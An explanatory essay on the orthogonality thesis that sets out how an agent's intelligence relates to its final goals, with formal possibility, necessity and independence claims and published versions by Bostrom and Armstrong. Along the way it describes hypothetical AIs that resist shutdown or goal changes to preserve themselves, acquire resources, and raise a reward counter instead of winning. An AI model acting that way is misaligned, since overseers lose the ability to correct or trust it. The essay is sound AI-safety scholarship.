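# How intelligence and final goals are related: possibility, necessity and evidential claims

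## What do intelligence and final goals mean in this debate?

This debate is about what, if anything, an agent's intelligence implies about its final goals. Suppose an agent reasons far better than any human alive. One common view is that it must want good things, because anyone clever enough would work out what is worth wanting. Stuart Armstrong wrote *General purpose intelligence* to argue against this view, and in a draft he described the instinct behind it as "if the AI were so smart, it would figure out the right morality". The opposite view is that an agent could be brilliant and want something pointless or terrible. A third view is that high intelligence makes some goals more likely than others without guaranteeing any.

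Much of the literature relies on one example, the paperclip maximizer. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), contains an early version. He imagined a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would resist any attempt to change that goal, and it would turn first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The goal is deliberately silly. As the Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* explains, paperclips carry little emotional weight, and nobody is likely to build such a machine. Whether such an agent is possible is disputed, but the example helps define the terms.

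### Agents, goals and utility

In this debate, an agent is a system that chooses actions for their likely effects. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) described an intelligent system as one that tries to achieve a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it. The description applies whatever the goal is, and whether the system runs on neural nets or theorem provers.

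A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with a final goal. The paperclip maximizer's final goal is paperclips, and it seeks steel and electricity only as means to that goal. Survival can also be an instrumental goal, even for an agent that doesn't value its own existence. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, pointed out that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay switched on, because it can't play chess when it is off.

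The same activity can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another, so a short period of behaviour may not reveal which it is. Alignment Forum's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article edited by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, describes a scenario in which aliens pay a million dollars for every paperclip that humans make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many paperclips, and while the payments lasted, their factories might look much like those of a paperclip maximizer. If the payments stopped, people would lose their reason to make so many, but the maximizer would still have its own.

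To compare actions whose results are uncertain, theorists use a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable the agent finds it. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability given the action:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action, o ranges over the possible outcomes, P is the agent's probability and U is its utility function. Suppose the paperclip maximizer has one day and two options. It can run its old machine, which will certainly yield 1,000 paperclips, or rebuild the machine, which it thinks has a 0.6 probability of working and yielding 3,000 paperclips and a 0.4 probability of failing and yielding none. If each paperclip is worth one unit of utility, running the old machine has an expected utility of 1,000, and rebuilding it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 3,000 + 0.4 × 0 = 1,800.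 The agent therefore rebuilds, and a working new machine is now one of its instrumental goals.

Another agent assigns the same probabilities but has a different utility function, which is 1 if at least 500 paperclips are ready for tomorrow's order and 0 if not. For this agent, keeping the old machine is worth 1 and rebuilding it is worth only 0.6, so it leaves the machine alone. The two agents agree on every fact but act differently because their utility functions differ. A lack of skill can instead affect the probability estimates. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, but misjudges the chance of a successful rebuild as 0.2, expects only 600 paperclips from rebuilding and passes up the better option.

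In this model, U represents the agent's goal, while its intelligence is reflected in the quality of its probabilities and its search for actions worth considering. The two can vary separately in the model because the formula represents them separately. Accepting the formula as a description of how an agent works therefore assumes that its goals are separate from its reasoning, and some agents may not be built that way.

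### Three senses of "intelligence"

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), the paper that gave the debate its present form, uses "intelligence" narrowly to mean something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Bostrom chose this sense because he wanted to work out what different kinds of system would do. A system that is very good at finding means to its ends can have large effects on the world whether or not anyone would consider those ends reasonable. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, thought the word "intelligence" had too many connotations and preferred "efficiency", but he kept the established term. His criterion was whether an agent can effectively achieve its goals in general situations, whatever its inner process.

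A definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter is close to this. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, state it informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Under this definition, the goals are given and intelligence is how well the agent achieves them, so a paperclip maximizer could score very high.

People often use "intelligence" more broadly, to mean general cognitive ability or good performance across many kinds of intellectual task. Bostrom's own 2003 definition of superintelligence was broad in this way, and its list of fields included "general wisdom" and social skills. Armstrong's human-level AI has to compose ironic limericks and debate the proper role of religion in politics at least as well as an average person. The broader sense overlaps considerably with the instrumental one, since planning well in an unfamiliar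 world takes wide knowledge. But it also includes abilities relevant to choosing ends, since an agent that excels in practically every field will presumably be good at moral argument too.

Bostrom wrote in 2003 that a superintelligence could answer ethical questions more accurately than humans can, in so far as reasoning and evidence can answer them. He still held that its designers would have to specify its original motivations. Being able to say what is right seems different from caring about it, and no definition of general ability can settle whether a highly intelligent system that could do the first would also do the second.

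Some philosophers use a "thicker" concept, under which an agent counts as fully rational or intelligent only if its ends are reasonable. Bostrom discusses Derek Parfit's case of Future-Tuesday-Indifference, which shows the difference. Parfit imagines a hedonist who cares about the quality of all his future experiences except those that fall on a future Tuesday. He would always choose great suffering on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day, although when Tuesday comes he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that and needs only the weaker claim that the man is not necessarily unintelligent, since he could plan flawlessly around his preference, for example by booking his operations for Tuesdays.

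On a thick definition, the paperclip maximizer is not intelligent, whatever it builds. The Alignment Forum article replies that if an agent can build Dyson spheres, vast structures that capture the energy of a star, then refusing to call it "intelligent" changes nothing about its behaviour or power. This seems right for the purpose of prediction. The thick definition also creates a problem for anyone who hopes to argue from intelligence to good ends. An observer could no longer tell from an agent's engineering that it was intelligent. The observer would first have to check whether its ends were good, which is what the argument was meant to establish.

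The instrumental sense of intelligence lets us ask how intelligence and final goals are related without assuming the answer, but it doesn't settle whether agents that actually become good at planning also tend to start questioning their final goals. Writers also disagree about whether the standard argument for AI risk relies on more than one sense of intelligence. Haggstrom (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, defends the argument against that kind of criticism.

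### Agents without a clear final goal

Asking what intelligence implies about an agent's final goals assumes that the agent has some, which is hard to establish for humans. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that people have a "complicated evolved mental ecology" of competing drives and ideals, that there is often no obvious way to identify a person's top goal, and that there might not be one. His later paper adds that people often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they do not know precisely what those values are. For example, someone who decides to have a child may feel little for children now but expect to love the child for its own sake later. That decision is consistent with already having the final goal of becoming someone who cares in that way, but also with wanting a certain role in life that brings the change of heart with it.

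Armstrong suggests an informal test, in which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream in any circumstances, ice cream is among its goals. The test is good at identifying systems that steer towards something, but less good at separating final goals from instrumental ones, because a determined ice-cream seller would also pass it. Even a final goal can be easy to misdescribe. Omohundro considers a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If its utility function rewards a high number in the register rather than actual victories, the robot could increase the number and stop playing. Until it discovered this, its goal might appear to be winning at chess.

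For machines, Armstrong distinguishes a prescriptive utility function, which programmers write into the system and the system then maximizes, from a descriptive one, which only summarizes preferences the system has for other reasons. If AI systems had prescriptive functions, he says, goals and intelligence would be trivially independent, because programmers could swap in any function they liked. Many designs, including neural networks, do not work this way, so he tries to argue for independence without assuming that AI systems have prescriptive functions.

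The expected utility theorem gives a theoretical reason to think that capable agents will at least act as if they had a utility function. As Omohundro presents it, an agent whose choices fit no such function can be exploited. Suppose a traveller prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. The traveller will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off by their own standards. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to find and remove such flaws, unless doing so took too many resources, and to make their goals explicit. If he is right, an agent's goals become definite and consistent as its intelligence grows, but this leaves open what those goals are.

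Bostrom is more cautious about the pressure on agents to become consistent. An agent that does not expect to meet anyone who will exploit its inconsistencies may have little to gain from removing them, and leaving them alone saves effort.

Very capable AI may not need to be an agent. Everitt and his co-authors report Eric Drexler's view that a research process in which AI tools do more and more of the work of developing AI could become superhumanly intelligent without any component that plans towards a goal of its own. They also raise the worry that people will have strong incentives to turn tools into agents, and that a system of specialized tools might acquire the properties of an agent anyway. The claim that a system of the kind Drexler describes could have any final goal is unclear until someone says what would count as its having one.

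### A short history

David Hume argued in the 1730s that reason does not supply ends. He called reason the slave of the passions and held that, as Everitt and colleagues put it, a passion can never rationally be derived. By reasoning, a person can learn how to get what they want, or that the thing they want does not exist, but the wanting has to come from elsewhere. The Humean theory of motivation, in the same tradition, holds that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Bostrom draws support from this theory but does not depend on it. Armstrong sees the modern thesis as an analogue of Hume's, with the thinner notions of intelligence and final goals in place of reason and morality.

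The paperclip example dates from around 2003. The Alignment Forum article on it credits Yudkowsky with mentioning it first, on a mailing list, and reports that he later said readers had taken the wrong lesson from it. In Bostrom's version, well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing the goal system. Yudkowsky says he had in mind a system whose makers gave it some other goal, but whose internal processes settled on one that looks arbitrary to humans. The two versions differ on how such an agent might come about, but either can be used to discuss whether one could exist at all.

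Several of the arguments took shape in 2008. Yudkowsky's essay *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008) warned against generalizing about what all minds do, since human minds are a tiny part of the space of possible minds. He wrote that even if one counts only minds that a trillion bits can specify, any claim about all of them has two to the trillionth power chances to be false. This argument would count equally against universal claims that have nothing to do with goals. Another Yudkowsky (2008) text, a book chapter, has a more memorable illustration, which Bostrom quotes. Old science-fiction magazines showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses, as though a giant insect would share the artist's idea of what is attractive.

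On instrumental goals, Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives*, published in conference proceedings in February 2008, that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their makers explicitly counteract the tendency. Bostrom called this work pioneering but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge like those people feel. He gave the example of filing taxes, which most people do to avoid trouble and which nobody would call a drive.

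Bostrom's 2012 paper brought the two lines of thought together and named them. The orthogonality thesis says, roughly, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis says that agents with very different final goals will often pursue the same means. Armstrong published a defence of the orthogonality thesis in *Analysis and Metaphysics* in 2013. He conceded at the outset that the thesis is false if taken literally, since an agent that wants above all to be stupid is unlikely to stay clever. He therefore defended a narrower version that excludes such goals.

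## How do possibility, necessity and evidential claims differ?

Armstrong's narrower thesis is about which agents can exist. Its critics often address a different question, such as which goals a highly intelligent agent must have or will probably have. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) presents the orthogonality thesis as the view that "in theory" an intelligent agent could pursue any goal, however bizarre. It then dismisses paperclip scenarios as "highly unrealistic", partly because what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That may be a good reason to think paperclip maximizers are improbable, but it doesn't show that they are impossible, which is what refuting the thesis as the paper presents it would require.

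### The claims in words and symbols

Let x be an agent, I(x) its level of intelligence and F(x) its final goal (or goals, taken together). G is the set of admissible goals, which, as in Armstrong, excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. M is a smaller set within G, for example the goals a decent person would approve of. The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is", ◇ means "it is possible that" and □ means "it is necessary that".

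The possibility claim is that for every level of intelligence and every admissible goal, an agent with both can exist:

∀i ∀g ∈ G: ◇∃x [I(x) = i and F(x) = g]

This formula doesn't imply that anyone will build such an agent. According to *Orthogonality Thesis*, a page on the explanatory website Arbital, orthogonality has no bearing on whether a human researcher would want to build an AI that makes paperclips or a nice one, though both are possible designs.

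As written, the formula is too strong for agents of low intelligence. An agent that can't represent numbers can't have the goal of proving a theorem about them. *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, treats the fact that some goals don't fit into a very simple world-model as a refutation of the orthogonality thesis. This fact does refute the formula, but the dispute is mostly about highly intelligent agents, and Armstrong's restricted version covers only those.

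Bostrom's phrase "more or less any" creates a different difficulty because it allows exceptions without listing them. *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) objects that indefinitely large regions of the space of goals cannot be combined with indefinitely large regions of the space of intelligence. Counting can't settle whether that is too many exceptions, because the possible and impossible goals could both be infinite in number. This would happen if, for example, the goals were numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and only the even-numbered ones were possible. Anyone who defends the possibility claim therefore needs to say in advance what belongs in G. Otherwise, they could call any impossible goal that a critic found another exception.

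The necessity claim is that every possible agent above some level i* has a goal in M:

□∀x [if I(x) > i*, then F(x) ∈ M]

This form also covers the view that intelligent agents must lack a particular goal, because M can be the set of all goals except that one. The Arbital page calls claims of this type "inevitablist". One of its examples is the belief that any AI, whatever its design, will have its own survival as its only final goal.

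An evidential claim gives a probability that an agent's goal is in M, given its intelligence and the process D that produced it:

P(F(x) ∈ M | I(x) = i, D) = p

The vertical bar means "given". D might be natural selection, a method of training AI systems, or a team of engineers with particular aims, and the probability can differ greatly between them. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) gives the example of a species that strives for its own extinction, which is possible but which nobody should expect natural selection to produce. Some writers use a D that describes no real process. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), for instance, uses a randomly generated utility function to represent ignorance about an agent's goals.

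The independence claim is that these probabilities are the same at every level of intelligence:

P(F(x) ∈ M | I(x) = i, D) = P(F(x) ∈ M | I(x) = j, D), for every i, j and M

Independence requires the condition to hold for every M, so it is not enough for it to hold for one. Suppose half the agents at each of two intelligence levels, one high and one low, have admirable goals. The admirable goal is always justice at the high level and always the relief of suffering at the low level. The probability of an admirable goal is the same at both levels, but independence fails because an agent's intelligence still predicts which admirable goal it has.

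### What follows from what

If M leaves out at least one admissible goal, the necessity claim and the full possibility claim cannot both be true, but they can both be false. Suppose that highly intelligent agents could want justice or paperclips, but none could have the final goal of counting blades of grass. Then it is false that all such agents must want justice, since some could want paperclips, and it is also false that they could want anything, since none could want to count grass. One coherent example of a brilliant agent with a terrible goal is therefore enough to answer someone who thinks that intelligence guarantees goodness, but establishing the orthogonality thesis requires an argument that works for every admissible goal.

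The same gap separates Armstrong's two counter-theses, which concern superintelligences that humans design. The incompleteness claim is that there is at least one goal no such superintelligence could have. This denies the full possibility claim for human-designed superintelligences, so one of the two claims must be true and the other false. The much stronger convergence claim is that all such superintelligences would have one of a small set of goals. If that set leaves out any goal, convergence implies incompleteness and so rules out full possibility. But convergence and full possibility could both be false, for example if people could build superintelligences with a million different goals but not with one further goal. Armstrong acknowledged that his argument against convergence has less force against incompleteness, although a critic of full possibility needs to establish only incompleteness.

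Convergence can also be read more weakly, as a forecast that the superintelligences people build will share a goal. If humanity builds three superintelligences and all three want to please their makers, the forecast is correct, even if people could have built thousands with other goals. Armstrong uses the stronger reading, in which convergence requires that designers who try to build in some other goal will fail.

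Possibility and independence do not imply each other, though they are easily confused. *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) seems to treat them as one idea in its one-sentence statement of the orthogonality thesis, which calls intelligence and final goals "independent variables" and says any level of intelligence "could be combined" with any goal. Every combination might be possible even if intelligent agents nearly always want knowledge and unintelligent ones nearly always want food. Conversely, suppose that only two final goals are possible and that agents at every level of intelligence split evenly between them. Learning an agent's intelligence would then reveal nothing about its goal, so independence would hold, but most conceivable goals would be impossible.

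Independence is even compatible with a necessity claim. If every possible agent had to value its own survival, the probability of that goal would be 1 at every level of intelligence, so learning an agent's intelligence could not change it.

If something is necessary, its probability is 1, but something can have probability 1 without being necessary. A dart has probability zero of hitting any exact point named beforehand, yet it always hits some point. Likewise, if there are infinitely many goals, a particular one might have probability zero and still be possible.

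### Kinds of possibility

The symbol ◇ can stand for several kinds of possibility. An agent is logically coherent if its description contains no contradiction. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) interprets Bostrom in this sense, as claiming that an arbitrarily intelligent system can have arbitrary final goals "without contradiction". An agent is physically realisable if it could exist given the laws of nature and the resources of our world. It is buildable by humans if people could make it, directly or through machines they make first. It is reachable by a particular training method if some run of that method would produce it.

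For any one agent, these form a chain:

reachable by a method humans can use → buildable by humans → physically realisable → logically coherent

None of these implications can be reversed. A mind that completes infinitely many calculations every second may be coherent without being physically realisable. A mind that arises only after billions of years of evolution on another planet may be realisable even though humans could never make it. A programmer could easily write a chess program that always tries to lose, even though a method that rewards winning is unlikely to produce one.

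Implications between necessity claims run in the opposite direction. If every logically possible agent above i* has a goal in M, then so does every physically realisable one, every one that humans could build and every one that a given method could reach, because each group is contained in the one before. Possibility claims are therefore easiest to defend, and necessity claims hardest, when they are about what is logically possible.

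This means someone can accept one kind of orthogonality claim and reject another without inconsistency. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay posted on LessWrong in April 2026, accepts what it calls logical orthogonality, the claim that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is a possible mind. It rejects empirical orthogonality, the claim that such goals remain a plausible result of realistic training, selection, self-modification and competition. The essay also lists observations that would count against its view, such as self-modifying systems that protect arbitrary inherited goals, or agents with rigid, narrow targets that regularly beat agents optimizing for intelligence. Such observations can test an evidential claim, but failing to find a paperclip maximizer in practice would not show that the idea of one is incoherent.

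Some disagreements depend on the order of "for every" and "there is". *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) separates a strong version of the thesis from a weak one. The strong version holds that more or less every pair of intelligence level and goal is compatible in any environment. The weak version holds that for more or less every pair there is some environment in which the two are compatible. The paper argues that an AI among rivals of similar power might do better, by its own current standards, if it visibly changed its utility function so that others would trust its promises. An AI far more powerful than anything around it would have no such reason to change. As the paper points out, its cases therefore count against the strong version but not the weak one.

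Their cases also show that "can exist" is ambiguous about time. An agent might start out wanting only paperclips and soon rewrite itself to want something else. It counts as an example if the possibility claim requires only that a combination of intelligence and goal occur, but not if the combination has to last.

*Orthogonality is expensive* draws a similar distinction between orthogonality in design and orthogonality at runtime. Orthogonality in design means that for every goal, people can build an AI that optimizes for it. Orthogonality at runtime means that there is an AI that can switch between arbitrary goals while it operates. Orthogonality at runtime implies orthogonality in design, because an AI that could switch to any goal would show that an AI can be built for each one. The reverse does not follow, because each goal might need a different AI.

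A training method might also be able to reach every goal but need a hundred times as much data for some of them. *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment* defines a "process orthogonality thesis", which is stronger than the claim that a method can reach every goal. On this thesis, one part of the development process makes a system intelligent and another gives it goals, and each part can vary greatly without much effect on how well the other works. One commenter on the post agreed that a strong version of the thesis is wrong, because an agent has to learn a goal that leads to good behaviour in training. Another participant in the discussion thought that the thesis might still hold approximately, since some changes to the process affect only a system's capabilities or only its alignment.

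People also use "possible" to mean "not ruled out by anything we know". Armstrong's Bayesian version of the thesis uses this sense. It says that, as far as anyone knows before the first superintelligent AIs exist, humans could build them with more or less any goal, if they could build them at all. He expected this version to narrow as people learned how AI would work in practice. This kind of possibility has no place in the chain. Someone who has not checked whether 1,009 is prime can truthfully say that, for all they know, it isn't, even though it is prime and there is no coherent situation in which it is not. Likewise, there may be a law connecting intelligence with goals even if nobody knows of one.

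### Cooper's classification

Sasha Cooper set out a fuller classification in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 1 May 2022. Cooper complained that advocates of work on AI risk switch between three claims: that AI with strange goals is possible, that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI, and that intelligence and goals have almost no relationship. Cooper calls this a motte and bailey, in which people defend one claim (the motte) when challenged but rely on a stronger one (the bailey) the rest of the time.

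The appendix to *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* sorts claims by the type of relation they assert (correlation, convergence or independence), their modal strength, their specificity and their destination. Correlation means that an agent's intelligence predicts its motivations. Convergence means that motivations become more predictable as intelligence rises, which is looser than Armstrong's definition because it doesn't require every superintelligence to fit the pattern. Independence means that intelligence and motivations are unrelated or only very weakly related. Correlation can occur without convergence. If less intelligent agents split evenly between food and safety, and more intelligent ones split evenly between fame and knowledge, intelligence predicts which pair of goals an agent chooses from, but the more intelligent agents' goals are no more predictable than the less intelligent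 agents' goals.

Modal strength is how firmly the relation holds. The relation can be theoretically possible, necessary or nearly so, or evidential, which Cooper uses to cover everything in between. A claim has strong specificity if intelligence predicts motivations well, if predictability rises quickly, or if agents converge on a small set of combinations. The destination is the kind of behaviour high intelligence leads to. It may be human-friendly, benign (meaning morally optimal), or neither, and benign behaviour need not be friendly to humans.

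Cooper adds that the type of relation is logically independent of its modal strength. For example, "convergence could happen", "convergence will probably happen" and "convergence is guaranteed" are three different claims about one relation. In Cooper's terms, Bostrom and Armstrong argue in their papers that neither correlation nor convergence is necessary, and their arguments have no implications for specificity or destination.

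Cooper's category of theoretical possibility should be split in two. It includes claims that a type of relation could hold, which are about a whole population, and claims that an agent with almost any given pairing of intelligence and motivation could exist, which are about a single agent. It is possible that intelligence and kindness usually go together, and also possible for a brilliant and cruel agent to exist, and neither possibility is evidence against the other.

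A statistical claim about intelligence and goals also has to specify the population it describes. In the comments, Steven Byrnes said he accepted something like "no statistical relationship" between the two if one selects from the space of all possible intelligent algorithms. He thought it much less likely that an AI made by human programmers would have a goal picked uniformly at random. One could define the space precisely by taking all 2^8,000,000 possible one-megabyte programs and keeping those that meet some test of intelligence. Cooper replied that it was hard to understand a statistical relationship in that space without imagining it filled with actual instances. The list of programs supplies the instances, but a probability also depends on how likely each program is to be chosen, and treating them all as equally likely is a further assumption.

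Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as orthogonal axes, like those of a graph. Cooper points out that an axis needs an order, and goals have no natural one. Nothing makes justice higher or lower than paperclips, and intelligence may not have a single natural scale either. Suppose that less intelligent agents want paperclips and more intelligent ones want to win at chess. The graph slopes upwards if paperclips are goal 1 and chess is goal 2, and downwards if the numbers are swapped, although the agents are the same.

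The vertical axis is meaningful only if one chooses a standard, such as how closely an agent's goals match a particular moral theory, and the graph then shows only how intelligence relates to that standard. Even with a standard chosen, a flat graph would not establish independence. Suppose all the less intelligent agents score 0, while half of the more intelligent ones score +1 and half score −1. The average is 0 in both groups and the correlation is zero, but one can still tell from an agent's intelligence whether its goals are moderate or extreme. The conditional probabilities used above avoid the problem, because they require only that an observer can tell whether a goal belongs to M.

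Cooper also ran two small polls on how people understand the thesis. In one, 14 of 16 respondents chose the answer that there is no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. Someone then pointed out that respondents might have read "no relationship" as "no strict logical implication", which would mean they were endorsing the possibility claim. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 picked answers that described theoretical possibility, but an early commenter had already said that "no statistical relationship" was clearly false, which may have discouraged people from choosing that answer. Cooper estimated that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists familiar with the thesis take it to be about independence. The polls show little more than that readers differ, because they had so few respondents and the majority view changed with the wording.

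### An example with 2,000 agents

Suppose a single process has produced 2,000 agents. Of the 1,000 highly intelligent ones, 990 have goals in M, and of the 1,000 less intelligent ones, 500 do. The numbers are invented, but they show how some of the claims can be true while others are false.

The ten highly intelligent exceptions refute the claim that every highly intelligent agent must have a goal in M. They also prove that some goals outside M are possible, but not that every goal is possible, since all ten might want paperclips. The independence claim is also false for this process, because the probability of a goal in M is 0.99 in one group and 0.5 in the other.

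Intelligence is nevertheless strong evidence that an agent's goal is in M. An agent picked at random from the 2,000 has a goal in M with probability 1,490/2,000, or 0.745. An observer who learns that the agent is highly intelligent should raise this to 0.99, which increases the odds from about 2.9 to 1 to 99 to 1, a factor of 34. A goal outside M is also evidence that an agent is less intelligent, since 500 of the 510 agents with such goals, or 98%, are in that group.

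Strong evidence about each agent's goal can still leave exceptions likely in a large group. If each new highly intelligent agent independently has a 0.99 chance of having a goal in M, the chance that a hundred such agents all have goals in M is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so at least one exception is more likely than not.

A perfect record would not establish necessity either. If the true rate of exceptions were 0.3%, a sample of 1,000 would contain none about one time in twenty. No sample, however large, includes possible agents that this process never produces.

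The numbers also depend on what counts as the process. Suppose the agents came from two workshops, one of which always builds in goals from M while the other never does. If the first workshop made 990 of the highly intelligent agents and 500 of the others, the totals would be the same as before, but intelligence would be unrelated to goals within each workshop. An agent's intelligence would then reveal a great deal about its goal to someone who didn't know which workshop it came from, but nothing more to someone who did. Both would be right, because they condition on different descriptions of D.

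### What would prove or refute each claim

In the table below, H(x) means that x is a superintelligence designed by humans, and ¬ means "not". Sampling can support or undermine the two probability claims but cannot strictly prove them.

| Claim | Form | What would prove or support it | What would refute or undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full possibility | ∀i ∀g ∈ G: ◇∃x [I(x) = i and F(x) = g] | An argument or construction that works for every admissible goal at every level | One admissible goal that no agent at some level could have |
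| Necessity | □∀x [if I(x) > i*, then F(x) ∈ M] | A proof that intelligence above i* rules out every goal outside M | One possible agent above i* with a goal outside M |
| Incompleteness | ∃g ∈ G: ¬◇∃x [H(x) and F(x) = g] | One goal, with a proof that no human-designed superintelligence could have it | A method by which humans could give a superintelligence any admissible goal |
| Convergence | □∀x [if H(x), then F(x) ∈ M], where M is small | A proof that every way of designing a superintelligence leads to a goal in M | One superintelligence that humans could design with a goal outside M |
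| Evidential | P(M given i, D) = p | A representative sample of agents from D at level i, with a share close to p in M | A representative sample with a share too far from p to be chance |
| Independence | P(M given i, D) = P(M given j, D) for every i, j and M | Large samples from D in which the mix of goals is the same at every level | A difference between levels in the mix of goals that is too large to be chance |

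## What do the published theses say?

Bostrom, Armstrong and Yudkowsky have each published a version of the orthogonality thesis, and none is quite the full possibility claim. The versions allow different exceptions, and "possible" does not mean the same thing in all of them. Other writers have restated them, often in stronger terms, so two people who disagree about "the orthogonality thesis" may be discussing different claims.

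### Bostrom's wording in 2012

Bostrom stated the thesis as follows: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely ..." In other words, he wrote, more or less any final goal could "in principle" go with more or less any level of intelligence.

The phrase "more or less" allows exceptions. Bostrom's examples include a very unintelligent system with very complex motivations and an intelligent, self-modifying mind that urgently wants to be stupid. He adds that a set of motivations might not belong to an agent unless it plays a real part in the agent's decisions, which takes processing power and perhaps intelligence. These exceptions rule out a goal only at some levels of intelligence. A goal that is too complex for a simple machine may suit a more capable one, and an agent that is already stupid can want to be stupid.

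Miller and colleagues read "more or less" as a sign that Bostrom was offering a guide to what is typically possible, not an infallible principle. On their reading, a critic would have to show that impossible pairings of an intelligence level with a final goal are common, because a single one would not refute him.

Bostrom explains "in principle" in a footnote, where he says the thesis implies that almost any combination of intelligence and final goal is logically possible. It does not imply that people who knew how to build a superintelligent agent would find it easy to give it an arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans. So if engineers failed for decades to give their systems the goals they wanted, that would not be evidence against the thesis. But Bostrom does not keep strictly to logical possibility. One of his suggestions for how the thesis could survive if Hume were wrong about motivation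 depends on whether it is "possible to build" a mind so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires.

The phrase "freely vary" could mean that nearly every point on the graph is a possible agent, that a single agent could change its goals without changing its intelligence, or that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated. The first reading fits best, because Bostrom writes that each point represents a logically possible agent.

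Bostrom also denies that the thesis makes agents unpredictable. If designers can reliably give an AI the goals they choose, knowing what the designers want helps to predict what the AI will want. A digital copy of a person's brain might inherit that person's motives. Bostrom says that it would be easier to create an AI that only wants to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, than one with human-like values. He evidently doesn't think that intelligent agents are equally likely to have any goal.

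The word "orthogonal" still encourages people to read the theses as statistical claims. In *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, Cooper looked at two discussions of the word on a statistics website and found that people took it to mean "not correlated" in by far the most popular comments.

### What changed in the 2014 book

Bostrom shortened the formal statement in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the new version, in which intelligence and final goals "are orthogonal", followed by the same "more or less any" clause. Bostrom removed the reference to axes along which agents freely vary, but kept the graph in the preceding paragraph.

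*How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* compares the two passages and points out another change. In 2012, the points on the graph were possible agents "modulo some weak constraints". In the book, Bostrom says only that "some qualifications could be added". The essay considers the book's wording an improvement, because an agent's limited memory rules out innumerable goals and so is not obviously a weak constraint. It then suggests a more modest thesis, that final goals can vary among possible intelligences much more than people would guess from humans and other animals. This thesis would be easier to defend, but it could be true even if large categories of goals were impossible for any intelligent agent.

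The sentence in *Mammalian Value Systems* that mixes independence with possibility comes from a looser summary at the start of the book's chapter. That summary replaces "more or less" with a general "with some caveats". The formal statement later in the chapter is still a possibility claim, so the thesis had the same modal strength in 2014 as in 2012.

Other people's restatements sometimes change Bostrom's thesis. Haggstrom discusses a version by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, "Any level of intelligence can go with any goals", and identifies it with Bostrom's thesis. This version omits Bostrom's "more or less", so a single impossible pairing would refute it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* goes further and describes the thesis as an "absolute separation" between intelligence and values, but the thesis doesn't require any separation inside an agent. If a chess player's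 love of the game had shaped all her reasoning, so that nobody could remove the love without damaging the reasoning, she would still be one point on Bostrom's graph. The thesis requires only that there could be other agents at the other points.

### Armstrong's draft and published paper

Armstrong avoids the problem with "freely vary" by dropping the phrase. He tries to show only that agents with the relevant combinations of intelligence and goals could exist, not that an agent's goals could change while its intelligence stays the same. He also concentrates on high intelligence, since one can always make an agent less efficient. His restricted thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goals, as long as the goals are of feasible complexity and do not refer intrinsically to the agent's intelligence.

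That last condition excludes some indirect cases, such as an agent that wants to impress people who want it to be less efficient, or one that wants to prove the Gödel statement of the more intelligent being it could become (roughly, a statement that this being could not prove). But Armstrong does not exclude goals merely because they are unachievable. For example, an agent could have the final goal of disproving modus ponens, the rule that B follows from A and "if A, then B". It would soon realise that it had to prove classical logic inconsistent, and it could keep trying.

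Armstrong considers two kinds of possibility: whether an agent could exist in theory, and whether humans could build it if they could build AI at all. On the second, he claimed in a draft posted on LessWrong in 2012 that if humans could build human-level AIs, they could build them with more or less any final goals, subject to the same two exclusions. He made the same claim about superintelligent AIs. In the published text, he claims only that there is "extremely little constraint" on the final goals such AIs could have. He calls this a weaker thesis and says his arguments make the stronger one more likely for agents that humans could build, but do not prove it.

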